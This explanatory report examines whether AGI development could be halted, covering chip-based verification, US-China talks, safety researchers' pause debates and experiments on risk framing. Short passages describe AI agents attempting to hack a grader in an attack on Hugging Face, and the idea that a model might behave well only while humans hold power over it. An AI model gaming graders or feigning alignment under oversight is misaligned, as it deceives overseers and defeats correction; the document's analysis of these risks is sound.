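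Nuclear weapons are the closest military precedent. Most states that considered building them stopped, but nine countries have them today. Restraint limited their spread but didn't prevent their invention. Limiting the spread of AGI would not be enough if the first uncontrolled system could kill everyone. AI Impacts makes the same point about nuclear power, arguing that two reactors are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. A limit on AGI would have to work almost perfectly for as long as the danger lasted.

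Maas lists three conditions that helped countries or companies give up technologies on their own. The technology had a long and uncertain path to success with no profitable products along the way, one institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He wrote in 2022 that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. The first two still are, because revenue from each improved chatbot helps pay for the next and several companies are competing. But the third has changed, since most Americans now think AI is developing too fast. Public hostility did much to hold back nuclear power.

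### How inspectors could catch a cheat

AGI would be harder to build in secret than biological weapons, which helps anyone trying to stop it. A laboratory that grows anthrax can look like a vaccine factory, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings with enormous power supplies. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments could count the chips as they leave the factory and track them to the data centres.

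However, finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Inspectors would have to examine the work being done on the chips or make sure surplus chips were switched off. Companies would object to having their work examined because of trade secrets, and governments would object because of military secrets.

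Counting chips also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that if an agreement limited only computing power, progress would continue through better data and algorithms. Some research, such as methods for spreading one training run over many small sites, could also undermine inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would therefore restrict certain research as well as chips. Restrictions on research are much harder to check, because a researcher can develop an algorithm with a notebook and a few ordinary computers.

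An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the best model when an agreement begins took 100,000 chips three months to train, or 300,000 chip-months. A country that hid 10,000 chips would need 30 months to match it. If better algorithms halve the computing needed each year, a secret project that starts one year into the agreement would need 15 months, and one that starts after two years would need seven and a half. If other countries take 12 months to find and stop the project, it can finish in time if it starts after about month 16. If limits on research slowed the halving to once every two years, that point would come at about month 32.

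*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, also finds that the time available to respond shrinks as computing power grows. In the model, the countries can sustain a pause as long as neither has to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating than it gains from cooperating. In one numerical example, the pause can last 18.9 months. If both countries also carry out safety research that the other can verify, it can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

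These figures depend on the example's assumptions and are not forecasts. Still, even 18.9 months would be useful if Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. People could also use a short pause to develop better ways of monitoring a longer one.

The model weakens another common objection, that the leader would lose its lead as soon as it stopped. Rivals progress partly by copying the leader, and they have less to copy as they catch up. Suppose a country is 12 months behind and half its progress comes from copying. If the leader stopped and there were nothing left to copy, catching up would take 24 months. But the rival could keep learning from existing models for a while, so it would take between 12 and 24 months. American agencies complained in September 2026 that Chinese developers were extracting capabilities from American models. If they are right, an American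 pause would slow China too.

### What Washington and Beijing say

Any effective halt would have to include China and the United States. Donald Trump said in November that no other country was close to them in AI, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). An agreement between two countries is easier to negotiate than one among dozens, but these two deeply distrust each other.

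At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, recalled that Beijing naturally saw American proposals for limits as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Even so, in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

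The suspicion remained when Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. His essay asked for cooperation with China and also for continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also cutting off China's access to computing power. She identified a real problem with the plan, since China has little reason to accept a limit that is also meant to keep it behind.

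Trump said that efforts to slow AI down were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The two governments still agreed later that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human abilities.

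The US and China also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents, such as an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the countries would allow.

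Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

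None of this commits either country to slowing down. Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would reject rules that might "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also repeated that whoever wins the race wins. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

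The American position is therefore a version of the race argument, in which regulation is acceptable only if the country keeps its lead. Chinese officials reject a slowdown designed in America that keeps the chip restrictions, but it is unclear from their public replies whether they would accept equal limits on both countries.

### Impossible, unlikely or costly

The claim that AGI cannot be stopped is wrong. With today's methods, frontier training needs scarce chips in large buildings, and a few companies and governments control most of them. If the United States and China both wanted a halt and opened their data centres to inspection, they could probably enforce one for a year or two, and perhaps longer if they also limited research. These physical constraints are better evidence than the historical cases, which are not enough to refute the claim because none involved a technology as profitable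 and as useful in war.

A permanent ban would be harder to enforce. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to find ever smaller projects, and the ban might eventually need the global surveillance that OpenAI warned of in 2023. Scher and colleagues propose a conditional pause, under a treaty that would end once AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. They admit that the treaty could fail because of countries that stay outside it or member countries that run secret projects.

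Even a temporary halt would deprive countries of some of AI's benefits while it lasted and require them to let foreign inspectors near commercial and military secrets. Under the draft treaty, enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could escalate to disrupting another country's projects, which could start a war. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with measures to increase transparency and trust. The incident channel could be one such early step, although neither government has presented it that way.

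A halt also looks unlikely at present, because neither government is asking for one. But this can change quickly. In May 2026 Sullivan said that the Trump administration's lack of interest in talks had "all changed in the past few weeks", after Anthropic announced its model Mythos. AI Impacts observes that people still cite the Fukushima disaster when they argue against nuclear power. A serious AI accident that people survived could similarly increase support for a halt.

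The weaker claim helps a lab defend its own decision to continue, because the lab can reasonably say that its rivals will probably carry on. But it is not an argument against governments attempting a halt, which would stop the rivals too.

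## How do AI safety researchers answer, and why have some changed their minds?

Before 2022, the people most afraid that AI would cause extinction rarely proposed not building AGI. Most hoped to solve alignment before anyone built it. Some have since decided that alignment research will not succeed in time and now campaign for a worldwide halt. Others continue their research, often at the companies they worry about, or think a pause would do more harm than good.

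### Why they seldom proposed stopping

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) caricatured the earlier attitude with a story in which people worried about AI try to design a perfectly good, godlike AI, then give up after fifteen years. When someone suggests stopping dangerous AI instead, they answer that it would be delusional to try to coordinate so many people. Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thought her colleagues were applying a double standard, because they worked harder when they met obstacles in alignment research but dropped the subject when they saw obstacles to slowing AI. She was describing only the people around her and said that others in the field might have had different experiences.

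Many AI safety researchers also wanted superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong about this, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to MIRI's mission and strategy update (January 2024). MIRI still expects a safe superintelligence to bring unprecedented prosperity.

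Some people expected faster progress to make the world safer. Grace quotes Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2015 that very advanced AI could help prevent other global catastrophes, so the sooner it arrived, the less time humanity would be exposed to them. She also suspected that some people had less noble motives, such as believing that AI could end ageing and not wanting to die waiting for it. Others found the work fascinating, didn't want to look like Luddites, or associated slowing AI with sabotage and terrorism.

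Yudkowsky thought refusing to build AGI would achieve little. In a passage Grace quotes, he wrote that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. If the leaders held back, he argued, they would only postpone the deadline for solving alignment.

Grace replied that even a two-year delay would be valuable. Safety researchers could keep working, relations between governments might improve, and the public could change its mind quickly, as it did about COVID-19 in February 2020. She thought her colleagues tended to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

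### When both sides would rather stop

Company leaders usually treat their rivals' plans as fixed. Grace used a simple game to show what happens if each side's best choice depends on the other's. A player who builds AI loses one unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose ten units. If everyone survives, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. The table gives one player's average result.

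| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If both have stopped, neither gains by starting again, so an agreement is much easier to keep than in an ordinary arms race.

The result depends on the chance of disaster, d. Building alone is worth 9 − 20d units, so it is worthwhile only if d is below 45%. At Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10%, the game would be an ordinary arms race, in which each side does better by building whatever its rival does. But this assumes that extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction meant a loss of 100 units, building alone would be worth 9 − 110d, and it would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. If the rival is building anyway, joining in is still worthwhile up to a risk of 90%, because a second builder adds no danger in this game. People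 who accept Hubinger's estimate and consider extinction ten times as bad as defeat should therefore want a mutual halt, even if they would refuse to stop alone.

In a more detailed model, Grace let each side divide its effort between safety and speed. She considered a rival that put everything into speed, and assumed a 7% chance that an unaligned AGI would cause doom. If the other side put all its effort into safety, it would have no chance of winning, but the rival would get half the benefit of its safety work. With her numbers, that side should still choose safety, because it was better for a safer rival to win than to win unsafely itself. Grace doubted that her models were very good, but they show that someone can accept that a race exists and still have reason not to speed up.

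### The case against a pause

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, held a debate on pausing AI. Eleven people had agreed to take part as individuals, according to *Debate series* (2023), including MIRI's Rob Bensinger and an anonymous researcher at a major AI company. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the arguments in *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten. Everyone involved thought AI might destroy the world but disagreed about whether a pause would help. Many had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause, but the organisers found nobody to defend that proposal as written.

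One objection to a pause is that chips would keep improving while companies were forbidden to train larger models, so developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. Engineers who might have corrected problems in a series of slightly better models would instead face a far more powerful one. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. A dollar would therefore buy about 15% more after six months, 74% more after two years and 16 times as much after ten. Better algorithms and money saved during the pause could make the leap larger.

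Governments could reduce the problem by also restricting chip production, or by raising the limit on computing power in steps. Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, answered that chips have too many other uses for a ban to be politically realistic, and that governments would probably end a pause hastily. Her objection is strong against a ten-year pause that doesn't restrict chip production and ends suddenly, but much weaker against a pause that lasts only a year or two or ends gradually.

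Another objection is that only careful developers would stop. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join labs based in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely. She also expected illegal labs to appear in countries with a pause and train their models on computers abroad. Alexander described a "surgical pause" meant to limit this danger. If the leading companies were two years ahead, they could stop for slightly less than two years just before AI became dangerous, and use the time for safety research without losing their lead. But nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how far behind the other companies are.

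The objection doesn't apply to a halt that includes the rivals. Alexander pointed out that governments could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others did. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, wants a global pause. Opponents of a pause sometimes cite Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, but Elmore wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* in June 2025 that he had told her he meant unilateral pauses would be bad.

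Belrose also argued that safety researchers need capable models. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to test their ideas on. She thought the theories they produced had done little good and might have misled people. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had anticipated some of the field's later direction in his book *Superintelligence*. A few alignment researchers told Alexander that they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

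This objection is much weaker than it was in 2023, because a pause now would leave researchers with far more capable models to study. Dario Amodei, who makes the same argument about the early models, says researchers can learn plenty from today's. Someone could still argue that researchers will learn more from the next generation, but that would be true of every generation until one was too dangerous to study.

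Many safety researchers also feared that asking for a halt would damage their credibility. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, predicted that the request would fail and that AI researchers would come to see safety researchers as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace answered that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that they have no moral right to endanger it. She thought safety researchers might fairly worry about being punished for asking, but shouldn't call asking a betrayal. People outside the field could also make the request, since they had no friendships with AI researchers to lose.

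The warning itself was less embarrassing than they had feared. Within six months of Grace's essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement. Later in 2023, Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. But this is only partial evidence against Byrnes, because a demand to stop, unlike a warning, threatens companies' business.

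### A pause that might not end

Some participants feared that a pause would last too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) noted that some moratoriums, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA, ended soon, while others became indefinite bans. He thought an indefinite pause on AI would probably do more harm than good. It would have to cover every country, and he expected enforcement to require increasingly harsh international pressure.

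Alexander considered a permanent world dictatorship unlikely, but he worried about a future without AI. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thought it more than 50% likely that within a century humanity would be in severe decline or extinct, probably from engineered diseases.

Alexander's estimates support a short pause better than a permanent ban. If the 50% risk were spread evenly over the century, two years without AI would carry a risk of about 1%, and not all of that would be extinction. Since he expected these crises to take generations, the risk in the next two years should be lower still. He was willing to try a carefully designed pause. Elmore objected that he seemed to assume researchers would eventually solve alignment. If they never did, the choice would be between no superintelligence and an unaligned one, so a long pause would be the goal.

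David Manheim, who favoured a pause while governments set up a regulator, concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. Those who opposed a pause expected alignment to go well. He thought most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

### From research to campaigning

MIRI's change of strategy fits Manheim's description. By December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, had written that the research it began in 2017 had "largely failed". Until 2023, MIRI still had more hope for a technical solution than for an international agreement, because the difficulties of an agreement seemed so obvious.

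Two developments reversed that ranking. GPT-4 was more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which made them more pessimistic about solving alignment in time. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. In March 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. The article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week.

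The public's reaction was therefore one reason these researchers changed their minds. They had long believed that AI could kill everyone, and people outside the field convinced them that others might support a halt. MIRI still wrote that its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. It also wants governments to prepare an "off switch", the laws and technical controls they would need to halt AI later if they refuse to do so now.

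MIRI (2024) set out a communications strategy under the heading "Shut it Down". It rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic and protect its reputation, partly because it thought other groups were already taking that approach, and partly because it believed a softened message would never persuade governments to do something so drastic. It planned a short book for general readers, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

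In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares also writes that more people should say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", especially if they work in AI policy. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of the idea and then treat it as shameful themselves.

MIRI claims that many people at more cautious organisations agree with it in private. Others have made similar accusations, including the safety advocate Connor Leahy in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a post indexed in EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. Outsiders can't check what people say in private, and someone who sounds milder in public may be less certain than MIRI.

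Not all of MIRI's staff supported the change. Lisa Thiergart thought the institute could contribute more by doing research, especially on safety standards, and by influencing decision-makers at AI companies. One reader of the January announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and thought this was too few to conclude that the problem was hopeless. Another worried that if MIRI told the public that alignment was extremely hard and companies then seemed to make progress, people would stop believing its other warnings.

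MIRI leaves protests to others. Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, organised a protest against Meta's open release of its language models and another before the UK's 2023 AI summit, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. Public campaigning brings in people whom safety researchers don't know and can't control. After a violent attack, reporters found that the suspect had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, PauseAI condemned the attack and safety insiders criticised it, while some anti-AI members of the public celebrated it.

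### Leaving or staying

A safety researcher at an AI company can work on the most powerful models, warn managers about problems and influence decisions that outsiders learn about only later. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and still said publicly that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. If every researcher who shared his view resigned, the company would probably continue with staff who were less worried about the risks.

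This argument is stronger for some jobs than for others. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so by staying at Anthropic he would have helped it build more capable models. Hubinger leads alignment research, and if he left, Anthropic would lose some of its safety work and might not build more slowly.

But safety work can also help a company build faster. Belrose wrote that alignment and capability are "almost inseparable", citing training with human feedback, which made language models less harmful but also turned them into useful assistants. She was arguing against a pause, but if she is right, safety researchers at AI companies are also helping to improve the product.

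Grace was sceptical of staying for a different reason. If the usual argument for extinction risk is correct, a superintelligence will pursue its own goals whoever switches it on, so that person's good intentions matter little. She admitted that real life is messier and that she would still "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

Leaving an AI company gives people more freedom to criticise the industry, which is why Geoffrey Hinton left Google. It can also make their warnings more believable, since outsiders find it odd that someone would help build a technology to protect people from it. But those who leave lose access to the evidence inside the company, and some go on to build AI elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

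The events of 2026 give some support both to staying at a frontier company and to leaving. Amodei called for a slowdown after more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked for tools to make one possible, and four days after Coxon resigned. But he gave other reasons for changing his mind, so it is uncertain whether the employees' request or Coxon's resignation influenced him much.

Not everyone inside the companies opposes a pause. The anonymous company researcher in the 2023 debate argued for a conditional one, which would begin when models reached a specified level of danger. Such a pause is easier to agree on in advance because nobody has to give up work already under way. But companies would have to keep the promise when continuing is most profitable, which makes the pause easier to abandon.

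### Doubts about the extinction argument

Belrose opposed a pause mainly because she thought alignment was going well. Her central claim was that AI systems are "white boxes", because developers can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do to a human brain. Developers train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all its connections in whatever direction improves its score. Belrose argued that this would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help the system earn good feedback. She also noted that most children grow up reasonably kind, even though parents have much cruder tools for shaping them.

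She also expected capabilities to improve gradually unless a pause disrupted that progress. Engineers could then use well-tested systems to help align slightly more powerful ones, and would not have to get everything right on the first attempt.

Byrnes and others replied that a system might learn to behave well only while people had power over it. In that case, good behaviour in training would be weak evidence of its goals. And developers can read every connection without understanding what the connections do together.

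The attack on Hugging Face exposes a gap in Belrose's argument. Gradient descent discourages misconduct that doesn't raise a model's score, but hacking a grader, as the agents tried to do, can raise the score, so training can encourage it. Still, the damage was small and OpenAI could learn from the attack, which is how Belrose expected engineers to make AI safer. The main dispute remains whether engineers would have the same chance with a much more capable system.

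Grace has her own doubts about the extinction argument. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she discusses reasons to think that superhuman AI might not pursue goals single-mindedly, or might have goals people would find acceptable. She still wants people to consider slowing AI down. An argument too weak to show that extinction is nearly certain can still be a good argument for a 5% risk, and she thinks a risk that large should make any responsible person doubt their own judgement that building AI is safe.

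### Do they now agree with the public?

Nobody has reliably measured how many safety researchers want a pause. In Lance Field's 2025 survey, most safety researchers thought people should build AGI "eventually, but not soon", but the sample may have included only seven of them. In the discussion where Elmore described Shulman's view, another commenter guessed that most effective altruists would oppose a pause because they thought it would increase the overall risk, but wouldn't support the companies' race either. Elmore blamed their opposition to a pause on their attachment to technological progress and their view of themselves as an elite. A useful survey would ask safety researchers separately about a halt by one country and a halt that included China, since someone like Shulman might reject the first and accept the second.

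MIRI agrees with much of the public that nobody should build superintelligence now. But unlike the 30% of Americans who wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI, MIRI wants people to build it once they know how to do so safely, and would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if they never did. Its case for a halt depends on the state of alignment research. Many people want a halt for other reasons, including distrust of AI companies and dislike of the AI they already have.

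MIRI's halt could last longer than many of its supporters expect. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) refers to stopping frontier development "for a very long time". Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people should try to align a superintelligence at humanity's current level of intelligence. They would prefer to enhance human intelligence first, for example by copying minds into computers, and let the smarter people solve the problem. MIRI's strategy update adds that regulators may find it hard to tell when AI development can safely resume, whereas the success of human enhancement would be easier to recognise. Voters who tell pollsters that companies should wait for proof of safety probably haven't considered waiting for human enhancement.

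## Does the way the risk is described change how many people want restraint?

Warnings about extinction make people think AI is more dangerous, but the measured effects are mostly small. There is some evidence that a frightening article increases support for a six-month pause. None of the main experiments tested whether a message makes people more likely to say that nobody should build AGI.

Some safety researchers want campaigns to talk openly about extinction, while others who share their goals expect to win more support by talking about jobs and children. Researchers call this choice of emphasis "framing". To measure its effect, they usually assign people at random to read different messages, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups probably comes from the message.

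Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments on news headlines at the University of Zurich. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment from the University of Delaware, funded by the Charles Koch Foundation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared campaign messages. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand stronger rules on AI. The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to focus groups and summarised their reactions in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Two other experiments, one of them for a master's dissertation at Oxford, used longer articles.

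| Study | Participants | What they read or heard | Question closest to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 Americans, March 2020 | One sentence on AI's promise, one on its dangers, both or neither | Banning AI altogether, averaged with two other questions |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and UK, February to June 2024 | Headlines on catastrophe, present harms or benefits, or none | A petition for responsible AI, and support for AI policies |
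| Benefits or risks | 3,165 Americans, May 2024 | An article of about 400 words on either, or only a definition of AI | Support for further development of AI |
| Fear or hope (the dissertation) | 1,200 Americans | A fearful, hopeful or mixed article on catastrophic risk, or none | A six-month pause |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans, October 2025 | 18 short messages on six themes | Which message would most make them act |
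| Engagious | Conservative and liberal men and women, July and August 2026 | Two versions of a script in favour of safety rules | Six regulations, none of them a halt |

All six appear to have measured reactions in a single sitting, so they don't show how long any effect lasts.

### Small effects on perceived risk

Hoes and Gilardi showed people five headlines, each with the opening lines of the story. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

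Among 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Among 4,800 Americans in June, the increase was 0.25 points, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing their ratings. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale.

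The ten-point result was also not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of effects they were testing. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would be expected to pass the usual test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The five-point results passed the stricter test, so the headlines probably did have a small effect.

Participants thought existential disasters were less likely than either benefits or present harms such as bias and misinformation. But they rated the impact of all three about equally if they occurred. This is hard to understand if they took the disasters literally, since everyone dying is far worse than people losing their jobs. Perhaps the ten-point scale left too little room to express the difference, or perhaps the disasters sounded like science fiction. If people don't see extinction as much worse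 than other harms, convincing them that it is more likely may do little to make them want to stop AGI.

Stories might have more influence than headlines. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test in which 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and the post attributes the differences between stories to how vivid readers found them. However, the researchers asked the same people about their concern before and after reading, so some may have guessed the purpose and given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. *Paper Summary* describes a survey of American and Dutch people that has the same weakness, because it gave every participant the same warning and had no comparison group.

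Experts' intuitions may not be a good guide to which arguments work. Grace and a colleague showed about 500 Americans various arguments that AI is dangerous, partly to see whether the public would also reject the arguments the two of them found weakest. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024), she calls it a "casual little survey" and says the results confused her.

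### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. If so, campaigners for restraint would have to choose between making people afraid of extinction and keeping them angry about current harms.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about AI's present harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In May 2024, among 3,000 Americans and Britons, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. In the larger June experiment, readers of the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which could be due to chance. In both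 experiments, they also rated present harms as slightly more likely, but these differences were too small to rule out chance.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking the finding as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured what readers worried about after seeing a few headlines, whereas some critics are concerned about where governments and researchers spend their time and money. A minister with one afternoon for AI policy may have to choose between subjects even if the public can worry about both.

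The result is reassuring for public campaigns, though, because a campaigner who warns about extinction probably won't make listeners care much less about deepfakes. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

### From fear to a pause

The dissertation comes closest to testing whether a warning about extinction increases support for restraint. The author wrote three articles explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them.

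The frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause on some AI development the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The pause question briefly summarized different opinions on the idea, so participants were not simply agreeing with a one-sided statement.

People who felt more afraid after reading were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to. Someone who hears that others are successfully reducing a danger has less reason to demand a halt. If feeling hopeful does lower support, an AI company could reduce support for a pause just by describing its safety research, even if the research is not going well. But the author didn't assign feelings at random, so some participants may have reported more fear because they already favoured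 a pause.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, perhaps because they had more faith that regulation would work, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The dissertation is therefore weak evidence that hope wins more support for regulation than fear does. Fear was also associated with more support for regulation.

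Readers found the frightening article less credible. The study used only one article for each emotion, so something other than the emotion, such as a particularly good example, could have caused the differences. The author also says the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and recommends interpreting the results with caution. Someone should repeat the study with several articles for each emotion.

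Bingaman and colleagues tested a much shorter warning. In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, they told some participants that AI could bring dangers, disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity". Others read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Everyone then said whether they supported AI development, public funding for AI research and a ban on AI. The researchers combined the three answers into a score from 0 (least favourable to AI) to 4 (most favourable).

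The average was 2.59 for people who read about progress, 2.41 for those who read about danger and 2.50 for those who read neither sentence. The gap between the first two groups was 0.17 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each of those groups, the one who had read about progress would be more favourable to AI about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect.

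Neither group differed significantly from the people who read neither sentence. The warning may still have had an effect, because each group had only about 500 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.09 points. A single sentence is also a weak treatment, as Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge.

Some participants also saw pictures. The pictures made no clear difference on their own, but they seemed to strengthen the effect of a sentence that matched them. Support ranged from 2.22 among people who read about danger and saw the villainous AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films to 2.70 among those who read about progress and saw Siri and Amazon's Alexa.

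A question about a ban is unusual in this research, but this one covered all AI, including Siri. The published scores combine it with the other two questions, so we can't tell from them whether the warning made anyone more likely to want a ban.

The 400-word articles gave people more to consider, covering health care, jobs, public safety and education. The positive article predicted personalised teaching, for example, while the negative one warned that students might stop learning to write and might spend more time with devices than with teachers. The researchers concluded that framing strongly influenced people's beliefs about AI and their support for developing it further. Because the negative article was about everyday harms, the experiment suggests that a campaign can reduce enthusiasm for AI without mentioning extinction. But people who become less keen on further development may still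 not support a halt.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and least compelling.

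Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This is compatible with the finding that catastrophe headlines make people think AI is more dangerous, because the studies made different comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read a warning with people who hadn't, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages with each other. A reader can take extinction more seriously than before and still find a message about children more compelling.

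Rankings like theirs can make a small difference look large. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition, and one about extinction would persuade 11%. If nearly everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, they would choose it almost every time, and the extinction message would rank far below it. The ranking also can't show whether the messages work, since all of them might persuade some people to act, or none might.

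Trippenbach and colleagues found a reason in focus groups to doubt their winning message, which was about jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A person might therefore choose the jobs message in a survey but respond by retraining rather than by writing to Congress.

Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it pulled the average for mental health down from near the middle. Different messages about extinction might have done better, although a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

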